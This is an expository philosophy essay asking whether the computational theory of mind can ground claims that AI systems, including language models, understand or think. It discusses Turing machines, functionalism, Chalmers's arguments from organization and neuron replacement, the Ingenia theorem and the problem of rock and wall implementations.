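# Whether the computational theory of mind can ground claims that AI systems understand or think

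## What the theory says and the argument built on it

The computational theory of mind holds that the mind is a computing system and that thinking consists of computations. It is a theory about human and animal minds, its roots are older than the electronic computer, and it remains the main working assumption of cognitive science. Its supporters mean it literally, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, the word "computer" is misleading because it suggests a programmable machine, while the theory requires only that the mind computes.

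The computational theory of mind has no single agreed version. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, describes a cluster of positions whose holders disagree about which kinds of computation minds perform and how those computations relate to the physical brain. Colombo and Piccinini, in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, distinguish strong versions, which cover every mental capacity including consciousness, from weaker ones, which cover perception, thinking and the control of movement but not consciousness.

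Many people argue from the theory that if thinking is computing, and AI systems compute, then a suitable AI system could think, and perhaps some already do. This argument has more steps than it appears to, and to see them we first need a definite idea of what computing is.

### Turing machines

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing asked which problems a person could solve by following instructions without any insight. He answered by describing an imaginary device with a tape divided into cells, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite set. A head sits over one cell at a time, and the device is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of current state and symbol under the head, a finite list of rules called the machine table specifies what to write, where to move and which state to enter next.

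Colombo and Piccinini give a very small example, a machine that turns every 0 on its tape into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. Slightly simplified, its whole table is this:

| Current state | Symbol under the head | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 | 1 | to the next cell | Working |
| Working | 1 | 0 | to the next cell | Working |
| Working | blank | nothing | stay | Halt |

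Suppose the tape reads 0 1 1 and the head starts on the first cell. It finds a 0, writes a 1 and moves to the next cell. There it finds a 1, writes a 0 and moves on, then does the same in the third cell. It then reaches a blank and halts, leaving 1 0 0 on the tape. The table doesn't specify what the symbols stand for or what the machine is made of. Any physical system whose parts change in the pattern the table lays down can serve as the machine.

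Turing argued that whenever a person can work something out by rote on strings of symbols, some machine of this kind can work it out too. The claim is now called the Church–Turing thesis, because the logician Alonzo Church proposed an equivalent one at about the same time. Turing also showed how to write any machine's table as symbols on the tape of another, the universal machine, which then does whatever the first would have done. A modern computer is in effect a universal machine with limited memory.

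These results concern what machines can compute and do not establish how people think. Colombo and Piccinini stress that a Turing machine may mimic a piece of human reasoning even if the person did not reason that way. The theory also does not depend on Turing's particular device. Nobody believes the brain contains a tape, and some versions of the theory allow analog computation, which works on continuously varying quantities rather than the separate symbols a Turing machine uses.

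### From nerve nets to a language of thought

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young mathematician, were the first to apply Turing's idea to the brain. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) starts from the observation that a neuron either fires or does not, and treats each firing as a statement that is true or false at a given moment. In their idealised model, a neuron fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active at once and no inhibitory input is active. A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes AND if it needs both to be active, and OR if it needs only one. Inhibition supplies NOT.

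McCulloch and Pitts's worked example is an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin only briefly, but feels only cold if it stays. They designed a small net that behaves the same way. Its "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one time-step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. Its "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They also stated that such nets, given a tape and the means to read and write it, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can.

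The nets in McCulloch and Pitts's proofs are fixed, although real neurons change as an animal learns. McCulloch and Pitts argued that every net that learns has an equivalent fixed net, but added that they did not regard this formal equivalence as a factual explanation of learning.

*Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states* (Piccinini, 2004) traces how philosophers took up the idea through Hilary Putnam. Putnam began in 1960 with the analogy that mental states are to brain states as the states in a machine table are to the physical states of the hardware. He used it to argue that the traditional mind–body problem is merely verbal, since a problem of the same form would arise for a Turing machine. In the same paper, he expressly rejected the claim that machines think.

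By 1967 the analogy had become a theory. In *The nature of mental states*, first published that year, Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a "functional state of a whole organism". His model is a machine table in which sensory inputs and bodily movements replace the tape, and each rule gives probabilities for what happens next instead of a single outcome. On this proposal, to be able to feel pain is to have the right kind of table, one that includes something like preferences and learning from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage.

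The position is called machine functionalism. Functionalism in general is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by what it is made of. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, gives a precise example of a machine that has two states, S1 and S2, and starts in S1. If it receives a "1" in S1, it emits "Odd" and goes into S2. If it receives a "1" in S2, it emits "Even" and goes back to S1. The machine thereby reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. Block holds that these rules fully define S1. To be in S1 is to be in the first of two states that are related to each other, to inputs and to outputs as the rules specify. One copy of the machine might realise S1 in gears and another in transistors. Functionalists hold that pain and belief are like S1, but with far more rules, and so could occur in physically different creatures.

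Machine functionalism had trouble accounting for thoughts, as opposed to pains. In 1972, Block and Putnam's former student Jerry Fodor pointed out that a table has finitely many states, while there seems to be no limit to the number of different thoughts a person could have. A list of unstructured states also doesn't explain systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".

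Fodor's remedy, in *The Language of Thought* (1975), was to focus on symbols rather than machine states. He proposed that the brain contains inner symbols that combine as words do in sentences. To believe that John loves Mary is to stand in a certain relation to an inner sentence built from symbols for John, loving and Mary. The same symbols can be rearranged to mean that Mary loves John. On this view, called classical computationalism, thinking is the rule-governed manipulation of such sentences. Part of its appeal is that it offers an account of how meaning could make a difference in a physical world. For example, a rule might find any inner sentence of the form "P and Q" and write down P. Although the rule responds only to the shape of the symbols, it never leads from a truth to a falsehood.

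The main rival, connectionism, became prominent in the 1980s, though it too descends from McCulloch and Pitts. A connectionist model is a network of simple units, each with an activation level that depends on the weighted sum of its inputs from other units. Programmers present examples and let a learning procedure adjust the weights, rather than writing rules for the task. The best-known procedure, backpropagation, measures the difference between the network's output and the correct one, then works backwards from the output layer, adjusting each weight to reduce the error. What the network learns is usually spread across many units, so it can be hard to name the concept that any one unit stands for. Connectionists count the networks' closer resemblance to the brain as an advantage. Classicists reply that networks account for systematicity only when they implement a symbol system, and the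 dispute continues.

### Three levels, and what a language model is

In 1976 the vision scientist David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels at which one can describe a computing system. The top level specifies what the system computes and why. The middle level gives the algorithm, meaning the steps and representations the system uses. The lowest level describes the hardware. At the top level, Block's machine distinguishes odd from even. Its algorithm switches between two states at every 1, but a different machine could keep a running total and check the last digit. Either machine could be made of brass or silicon. So "the same computation" has at least two meanings, because two systems can compute the same thing in entirely different ways.

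A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large connectionist network. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer combines the numbers for each token with information from earlier tokens and then transforms the result. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually followed, and uses backpropagation to adjust all the weights slightly so that this token becomes more probable. It repeats this through an enormous body of text. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its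 replies, and problems whose solutions a program can check. The weights normally stay fixed when the model is in use. The model produces a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text, so it can write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Nobody wrote the procedure that the finished network follows, so someone could fully understand the training method and still not know which algorithm it produced.

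### What "understands" and "thinks" can claim

People who argue about whether such a model understands anything are often arguing about different things. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues offer a framework for sorting out these claims. They treat each claim as having the form "S understands T" and ask for a specification of both S, the system, and T, what it is supposed to understand. S might be a trained model by itself, the same model with internet access, or the model together with the person who prompts it. T might be English grammar or a patient's grief. It is harder to specify what "understands" means.

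Their central example is two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test items right. EQUATION calculates the distance as half the acceleration of gravity times the square of the time. This formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION gets only 76%. If understanding consists in performing well on the test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. If the score is only evidence of something inside the system, EQUATION has the better claim to understanding, because it contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only instances of that relation.

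Chen and colleagues call the two underlying views ability-based and model-based. On an ability-based account, understanding something means being able to answer questions about it, make predictions and solve problems. This need not favour LOOK-UP, because a serious test of ability includes cases outside the stored table, which LOOK-UP cannot handle. But it is hard to infer a general ability from a finite set of successes, and to say how general it is. On a model-based account, understanding requires an inner representation whose structure matches the structure of the subject. However, a system might have such a representation and not use it. If somebody's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but the person misapplies the law whenever it comes up, most people would hesitate to say that the person understands it.

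"It understands" may mean only that a system performs reliably, including on unfamiliar cases, or it may mean that the system has an inner model of the subject and uses it. "It thinks" usually means something different. It can mean, for example, that the system reasons, getting from a question to an answer through intermediate steps that each depend on what came before. LOOK-UP does not reason in this sense, however often it is right. A system could also have a good inner model of one narrow subject and hardly reason about it.

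A stronger claim is that the system has beliefs. For functionalists, a belief is a state that represents things as being a certain way, responds to evidence, and combines with other beliefs and with desires to produce action. This matters for understanding too, since many philosophers take understanding to be a kind of knowledge and knowledge to involve true belief. Chen and colleagues note that whether current AI systems have beliefs is controversial, and suggest that one could extend these accounts of understanding to machines by replacing beliefs with representations that are not beliefs.

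They also list two requirements that one might add to any of these. The first is the right history. Perhaps a system understands strawberries only if its inner states or abilities are causally connected in the right way to actual strawberries, for instance through the photographs or texts in its training data. The second is experience, since someone may hold that nobody really understands grief without having felt it.

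That second requirement brings in consciousness. Whether there is anything it is like to be a system is a separate question from whether the system reasons or has an accurate model of chemistry. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding needs consciousness, and the weaker versions of the computational theory do not claim to explain consciousness. An argument from the theory to thinking machines can therefore succeed or fail without settling whether any machine is conscious.

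### The argument

Set out in full, the inference from the theory to an AI system runs as follows.

1. Human thinking is computation of some kind, K.
2. Whatever carries out K thinks.
3. This AI system carries out K.

Therefore, this AI system thinks.

K is a placeholder for a description that nobody can yet supply for human thinking as a whole. The argument is valid, and the conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone. The first premise is included to explain where K comes from and to give some reason for believing the second.

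The computational theory of mind supplies only the first premise. This is easy to miss because "thinking is computation" has two readings. It may mean that human thinking is a computational process, in the way that a banknote is a printed pattern on paper. A perfect forgery has the same pattern but is not a banknote, because a banknote must also come from an authorized issuer. Or it may mean that thinking is nothing more than carrying out K, in which case anything that carries out K thinks, by definition. Premise 2 follows only from the second reading, which is an additional claim that may be called computational sufficiency.

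Piccinini draws the line in the same place. He defines computationalism as the hypothesis that the relations among mental inputs, outputs and inner states are computational, which leaves open whether those relations make the states mental. Functionalism makes roles constitutive of mental states without requiring the roles to be computational. A person can hold either view and reject the other. Computational sufficiency requires something like both, and Putnam combined them in his account of pain, on which being able to feel pain was having the right kind of organisation. Fodor's theory does not have to combine them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who accepts the language of thought can hold that mental processes are computations while denying that a belief's functional role makes it the belief it is.

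Others have written as if the theory went further. Colombo takes it to entail that the same kind of mental state can occur in biological and non-biological systems. That follows if the theory identifies mental states with computational ones, but not if it is a claim about how human minds happen to work. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, was more explicit, holding that being a physical symbol system, roughly a physical computer, is both necessary and sufficient for thinking, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*. The claim that it is sufficient is a version of premise 2, which Newell put forward as a hypothesis in its own right.

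Premise 3 is a claim about a particular machine, so no theory of the human mind could establish it. If a Turing machine can compute K, then a computer with enough memory and the right program could carry it out. People sometimes appeal to this fact about universal machines to defend premise 3, but it supports only the conclusion that some possible AI system would satisfy the premise. It is no evidence that a present language model does, since the model might reach similar answers by a different algorithm. Whether a different algorithm would matter depends on the level at which K is specified, and a defender of the argument has to choose one. If K is just a pattern of inputs and outputs, premise 3 is easier to satisfy and premise 2 harder to believe. Including more of the human algorithm in K has the opposite effect.

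"Thinks" must also have the same meaning throughout the argument. Evidence that a model performs reliably supports a conclusion about beliefs only if someone has shown that the performance comes from the computation that premise 2 links to belief.

Defeating the argument would not show that machines cannot think. K is supposed to be sufficient for thinking, and no one has claimed that it is necessary. A system that fails premise 3 might think through some other computation. Even if human thinking turned out not to be computation at all, a machine might still think in its own way, but the case for that would have to rest on something other than the computational theory of mind.

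## From explaining minds by computation to making them

Premise 2, that whatever carries out K thinks, takes the argument from a theory of human minds to a claim about machines. The philosopher David Chalmers gave one of the most explicit defences of this step in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), written in 1993. He distinguishes computational sufficiency from computational explanation, the thesis that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognitive processes and behaviour. Premise 2 depends on sufficiency, whereas psychologists who model memory or vision need only the explanatory thesis.

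Piccinini separates computationalism from functionalism, which leaves room to accept either without the other. A philosopher who identifies beliefs with states of living nerve tissue can use a computation to explain why people draw the inferences they do, and still deny that a silicon device with the same pattern of states has beliefs. A functional role also need not be computational. One of Fodor's early examples of explanation by function was the car engine, where a valve lifter is whatever opens the valves that let fuel into the cylinders. Camshafts do this in some engines and other parts do it in others. A valve lifter can therefore take several physical forms, but its causal role is to lift valves, not to compute, and a program that models an engine lifts no valves. So multiple realizability isn't enough to establish premise 2, which also requires that a computation can fill the role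 in question.

### Minds as patterns of causes

Chalmers argues that mental roles are of this kind. He calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its "causal topology", regardless of what the parts are made of or how they affect one another. A property is an "organizational invariant" if it survives every change that preserves this pattern, such as stretching the system, swapping a neuron for a chip with the same inputs and outputs, or replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one. Most properties are not organizational invariants. Flying is not one, because an aeroplane on the ground can keep its causal topology. Neither is digestion, because if metal parts gradually replace a stomach's while preserving the causal pattern, at some point the system stops breaking down food.

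Chalmers then argues that mental properties, unlike digestion, are organizational invariants, and that a computation can specify any causal topology, provided that each part has only finitely many states that matter. He describes the brain as a list of parts, with rules that determine each part's next state from the current input and the present states of all the parts. On his account of implementation, which the next section examines, anything that implements these rules shares the brain's causal topology and therefore has every mental property that the brain has because of that topology.

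The causal-role account of the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis supports the first step for states such as belief. The belief that it is raining is, very roughly, the state that the sight of rain tends to cause and that makes a person who wants to stay dry reach for an umbrella. If that is all there is to having the belief, a system with the same pattern of causes has it too. Chalmers makes an exception for mental states that depend on the surroundings. Nobody can know that it is raining when it isn't, for example, so the computation supplies only what the brain itself would supply.

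Anyone who thinks that belief also requires living tissue or a particular history will reject the account. Piccinini's *The Mind as Neural Software?* presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If causal topology includes enough detail to fix everything a system does, it also captures the causal side of digestion and combustion, so minds are not special in this respect. If it leaves out enough detail to exclude digestion, there is no reason to think it captures everything mental.

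I think the first half of the dilemma can be answered. A computation might capture the whole causal pattern of digestion, but a copy of that pattern would still digest nothing, because digestion by definition involves food.

The other half is harder to answer, because answering it requires a positive reason to believe that thinking has no such extra ingredient. The causal-role account provides that reason only to people who already accept the account. It also doesn't cover experience, which Chalmers doubts can be defined by its causal role, so he needed a different argument for experience.

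### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that a system's experience depends only on its organisation. His argument builds on a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, until the whole brain is silicon. The person talks and reasons as before throughout, and it doesn't seem right to say at any step that the mind has just disappeared.

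The "dancing qualia" version (qualia are the felt qualities of experience) starts by supposing that the silicon duplicate's experiences differ from the original's. Somewhere along the series there must then be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences, say red in one and blue in the other. Chalmers imagines taking the system in which the differing circuit is neural, installing the silicon version beside it, and adding a switch between the two. Flipping the switch would change the experience from red to blue. But the two circuits do the same job, so everything the person says, remembers and judges would stay the same. However often someone flipped the switch, the person would never notice the colours alternating. Chalmers considers this absurd and concludes that the duplicate's experiences are the same as the original's.

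Many specialists find this sort of reasoning persuasive, though it assumes a good deal. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey, reports a median estimate of 90% that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle, and lists gradual replacement among the reasons given.

The argument assumes that the chips could exist. A neuron does more than fire, and a replacement would have to reproduce everything it does that matters. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes doubts about the "Neuron Doctrine", the view that firing is the only brain activity needed to explain cognition. If the doctrine is false, one response is to add more detail to the computation, but silicon might be unable to supply that detail. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is consistent with laws of nature under which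 only neurons, glia (the brain's other main cells) and similar materials can realise the necessary organisation. Under such laws, every functional duplicate of a conscious brain would be conscious, but no computer could be such a duplicate.

The argument also assumes that a person could not miss so large a change in experience. A philosopher who ties experience to biological material can answer that her view predicts the person would miss it, because the switch changes the experience but preserves every process by which the person could notice the change. How absurd this seems depends on how much authority one gives people over their own experience.

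Gradual replacement adds less to an argument about thinking, as opposed to experience, than it appears to. The operation preserves the pattern of causes. If thinking consists in that pattern, it continues by definition, and the conclusion already follows from the causal-role account. If thinking needs something more, the patient's unchanged conversation doesn't show that this extra element is still there.

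There is also a gap between a brain made of chips and a computer running a program. Chalmers tries to close it by extending the series. Tiny demons take over the neurons' jobs, then one demon replaces two neighbouring demons, and so on until a single demon keeps track of the whole brain with marks on paper. The argument requires each merger to preserve the original causal pattern, and whether it does depends on what counts as implementing a computation.

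Even if every step works, these arguments support only a very detailed K. Chalmers sets the relevant level at neurons "or higher", fine enough to determine the causes of behaviour. A language model does not copy anyone's brain at that level. His argument could therefore be sound, and some possible computer could think, without supporting premise 3 for any existing system. To extend the argument to language models, a defender has to show that a much coarser K is sufficient. Replacing neurons one by one cannot show that, because it preserves the fine detail.

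### Simulated storms and simulated sums

A familiar objection is that we have no more reason to expect a computer model of a mind to think than to expect a computer model of a hurricane to blow down trees. John Searle and Stevan Harnad both made versions of this objection.

But a simulated calculation is still a calculation. Block's machine from the previous section reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. If a laptop simulates a brass copy of that machine, the laptop actually works out whether the number is odd. So calling a system "only a simulation" doesn't settle whether it thinks until we know whether thinking is more like a storm or a calculation.

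Chalmers's test is whether the property is an organizational invariant. Being a hurricane fails the test because it essentially involves wind and air. He sees no comparable ingredient in cognition. His view seems most convincing for reasoning in the narrow sense, such as inferring P from "P and Q" or finding a mate in three moves, where the steps are just as good whatever carries them out. It is less convincing for thirst, which is bound up with a body's need for water. An intermediate case is understanding what a strawberry is, at least for anyone who thinks this requires some causal connection to strawberries. The comparison with calculation may therefore hold for only some mental capacities.

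The word "simulation" also covers two different kinds of program. One has parts that correspond to the parts of the original and affect one another in the same pattern. The other predicts the original's behaviour by a shortcut, as LOOK-UP does with falling objects. Chalmers's reply applies only to the first kind. A program that stored a person's likely answers to a million questions might simulate an interview with her quite well, but it would contain none of the reasoning behind her answers.

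### From computable physics to a thinking computer

People often use a shorter argument, which says that the brain obeys physical laws, that a computer can work out what any system obeying those laws will do, and that a computer can therefore simulate a brain and so can think. The step from simulating a brain to thinking assumes computational sufficiency (premise 2), so the argument cannot support that premise. At most, it shows that a computer could match whatever a brain does.

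Even that much doesn't follow from the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns what a person can work out by rote, not what nature can do. Piccinini finds this confusion in the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrongly took McCulloch and Pitts to have proved that a suitable finite neural network can realise anything that someone can describe completely and unambiguously. Bad arguments from the thesis to the conclusion that the mind is computational multiplied afterwards.

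The shortcut depends on a claim about physics now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Ordinary Turing machines cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced a universal quantum computer that could. The principle is a conjecture, though known physics gives little reason to doubt the part that matters here. One worry is that brains involve continuously varying quantities, which a digital computer has to round off. Chalmers replies that the brain is too noisy for its proper working to depend on the tenth decimal place. A simulation that rounds may not do what a particular brain did on a particular occasion, but it will do something the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different. He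 accepts that his view would be false if thought depended on uncomputable physical laws, on infinitely precise quantities or on something non-physical that no computation could capture.

People also cite a theorem about neural networks in the same spirit. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that networks with a single hidden layer are universal approximators. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some such network matches the function to within that margin across the whole range. The argument is that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a big enough network can produce it.

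Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, point to three gaps in this reasoning. The theorem guarantees that the network exists but not that training on finite data will find it. It covers a fixed range of inputs, while life keeps producing new kinds of input. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate. One could add that the theorem concerns only outputs, so it has no bearing on whether a network that matches a thinker's outputs produces them by thinking.

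Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, go much further and hold that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They argue that computers can run only the models that people or training procedures give them, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a complex system such as a human being in its surroundings. The formal part of the argument relies on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They borrow an example from Ole Peters's work on ergodicity in economics, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since 1.05 is halfway between the two factors. But a typical player loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, and the square root of 0.9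 is about 0.95. They argue that human life is non-ergodic and that a model's success on past data therefore doesn't guarantee future success.

The lack of a guarantee does not make success impossible. People lack one too, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe intelligence as the brain's ability to respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation. A process can also be non-ergodic without its future differing from the training data. Suppose everyone receives one of two differently biased coins at birth and tosses it for life. Nobody's lifetime average matches the population's, so the process is non-ergodic, yet data from one generation would be an excellent guide to the next. Landgrebe and Smith also expect machines to fail on sequences absent from their training material, which is hard to reconcile with AI systems' recent proofs solving open mathematical problems.

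Their reply to the argument from physics is stronger. The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle implies that a machine could simulate a brain given the equations and the exact starting state, but no one could specify these for some 10²⁶ interacting particles. This rules out particle-by-particle simulation as an engineering plan, but it doesn't show that a thinking machine would need a description at that level. Copying a calculator, for example, doesn't require knowing the positions of its atoms. They add that an exact simulation would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system, but a living brain also follows only one.

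The philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, gave an older argument that human mathematical ability exceeds that of any computer. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. Each such system F has a "Gödel sentence", which is in effect the claim that F cannot prove that same sentence. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning were equivalent to F. F cannot prove its Gödel sentence, but Lucas and Penrose hold that the mathematician can see that the sentence is true. They conclude that her reasoning is not equivalent to F or, by the same argument, to any other such system.

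Most logicians reject the argument because it requires the mathematician to see that F's Gödel sentence is true, when she can see only that it is true if F is consistent. F can prove that conditional too. To assert the sentence outright, she has to know that F is consistent, and Chalmers notes that there is no reason to think people can determine this for every formal system. A system that captured all of someone's mathematical reasoning would be enormously complicated, and she might not recognise it as a description of herself. It might also be inconsistent, in which case the theorem would not apply. Penrose has speculated that uncomputable effects of quantum gravity play a part in thinking, but there is no evidence for such effects in current physics.

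### Possible in principle, impossible to build?

One can also accept the computational theory of mind and deny that anyone could use it to build a mind. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that cognition is a form of computation and that some algorithm therefore produces human behaviour, but they deny that engineers could find that algorithm, or even a rough approximation to it, in a realistic amount of time.

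Their argument concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from data about people. The data are pairs consisting of a situation s and something that a person might do in it, which she draws from a distribution D. Situations are strings of up to n bits. For each situation, some set B_s of the possible behaviours B is human-like. If 4 out of 16 behaviours are human-like in every situation, an algorithm that picks at random will be right a quarter of the time. Dr. Ingenia has to find an algorithm A, with a program no longer than some limit K (a length in bits here, not the computation K of premise 2), such that

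Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

A must pick a human-like behaviour more often than chance by a margin ε(n), and she needs to succeed only with a probability of at least δ(n). Both quantities can be tiny as long as they are "non-negligible", which means that for large n they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. With situations 1,000 bits long and d equal to 2, an advantage of one in a million would be enough.

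Van Rooij and colleagues make their imagined engineer's task easier in other ways too. Her data contain no errors, she can sample as she likes, she can use any existing or future learning method, and a suitable algorithm is guaranteed to exist. They reason that if the task is hopeless even under these conditions, it must be worse for real engineers, whose data come from the internet.

Their result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, is that the task is intractable. It is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. On the standard assumption that some of those problems cannot be solved quickly, the resources Dr. Ingenia needs will grow astronomically as situations become more complex.

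The proof uses a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The data are strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and the problem is to tell which of two cases holds, given that one of them does. Either some efficient program of limited length predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does appreciably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this problem is intractable, even though the two cases are so different. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could feed it the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh samples. After enough repetitions, if the best program beat chance, the first case would almost certainly hold, and otherwise the second would. That would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Since none exists, van Rooij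 and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia has no fast method either.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, but can be any distribution from which a computer can sample efficiently in the proof. The strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance may have nothing to do with people, so a method that learns human behaviour need not work on them. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every learnable-looking pattern, which computer scientists already knew in outline.

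His test case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If "situations and behaviours" is replaced with "photographs and labels", the same proof would show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it years ago. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The mistake is like concluding that a particular puzzle is hard because some puzzles of its type are. Human behaviour is highly structured (a person's chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess, for instance), and a learning method can have built-in tendencies that suit that structure.

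The most promising defence of the theorem is that human behaviour is close to arbitrary. van Rooij and colleagues hold that people can in principle carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so the data may contain patterns as hard to learn as any in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the data include the written working. If they don't, the problem may be hard for uninteresting reasons. For example, no method could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but other people couldn't predict them either, and nobody counts that against human intelligence. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that it is easy to learn.

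His objection seems to me decisive against the theorem as a result about human-like AI.

Van Rooij and colleagues had inferred from the theorem that any AI system built in the near future can only be a "decoy", wrong about human behaviour in exponentially many situations. Without the theorem, experiments have to determine how closely a given system resembles people.

Part of van Rooij and colleagues' case survives, however. They use "makeism" for the views that cognition can be built in a computer, that building it is enough to explain it and, for some makeists, that explaining it requires building it. The theorem was supposed to refute the first claim. The second faces a separate difficulty, which they illustrate with sorting. Many algorithms can sort a list, so a correctly sorted list doesn't show which one was used. Similarly, engineers might one day train a network that thinks and still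 not know which computation makes it think, or whether humans use the same one.

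## When a physical system counts as computing

Premise 3 is that a particular AI system carries out K, the computation that human thinking is supposed to be. A computation in Turing's sense is an abstract pattern of states and rules, while a brain or a chip is a physical object. Philosophers call the relation between the two implementation. If the conditions for implementation are too weak, premise 3 is trivial, because every AI system carries out K and so does every rock. Premise 2 would then imply that rocks have minds. Putnam, who had founded machine functionalism, came to believe that the conditions are that weak, and he gave up the theory.

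### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The simplest definition of implementation requires only a mapping from an object's physical states to the states of an automaton (an abstract machine defined by a table of which state follows which). The object implements the automaton if, wherever the table has state A followed by state B, a physical state mapped to A is followed by one mapped to B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, this "simple mapping account" goes back to Putnam's papers of the 1960s.

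In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that on this definition every ordinary object implements every finite automaton that takes no input. Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The proof can be illustrated with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, running A, B, A, B, A, B, A in seven steps. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. If s1 is the range of states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the range for the second, and so on up to s7, we can define a as "being in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "being in s2, s4 or s6". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, so if a is mapped to A and b to B, it implements the automaton on this definition.

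The same method works for any automaton. One that goes through the states A, B, C, A, B, C, A only requires a different grouping of the minutes.

Searle (1990) made a similar claim about the wall behind him in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. He held that the wall was implementing WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in it had the same form as the program. He also held that a big enough wall would implement any program, including whatever program the brain runs. Searle gave no proof, but the philosopher Jack Copeland later constructed one. Shagrir explains in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that the proof works if different parts of the wall can count as the computer's registers at different moments.

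Searle argued that the problem comes from how people define computers. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so it can't be made from just any material. A computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, and everything has such states. The argument is still used today. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) relies on Putnam's proof to conclude that a system's computations give no grounds for attributing consciousness to it.

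### What the rock would have done

Chalmers and Copeland both reply that Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did, whereas an automaton's table also covers what would happen in other circumstances. At 12:02 the rock enters s3, labelled A, and a minute later it enters s4, labelled B. But it reached s4 partly because of the sunlight and draughts at that moment. If a cloud had passed over, the rock might have entered a state with no label. On the causal version of this reply, being in s3 has to bring about s4, and the rock fails for the same reason. Copeland also objects that Putnam chose the labels after the fact. They don't cover the rock's state at 12:08, so nobody could use them to predict whether it will then be in A or B.

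But Chalmers found that a small change restores much of Putnam's result. Suppose the rock has a watch attached. If odd ticks count as A and even ticks as B, the alternation is reliable in sun or shade. More complicated automata may have states that a given run never reaches, so the rock also needs a "dial", meaning anything that stays in whichever of its many positions someone puts it. Chalmers proves that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input. This doesn't worry him, because such an automaton can only go through a fixed sequence of states, while a mind must be able to respond differently to different circumstances.

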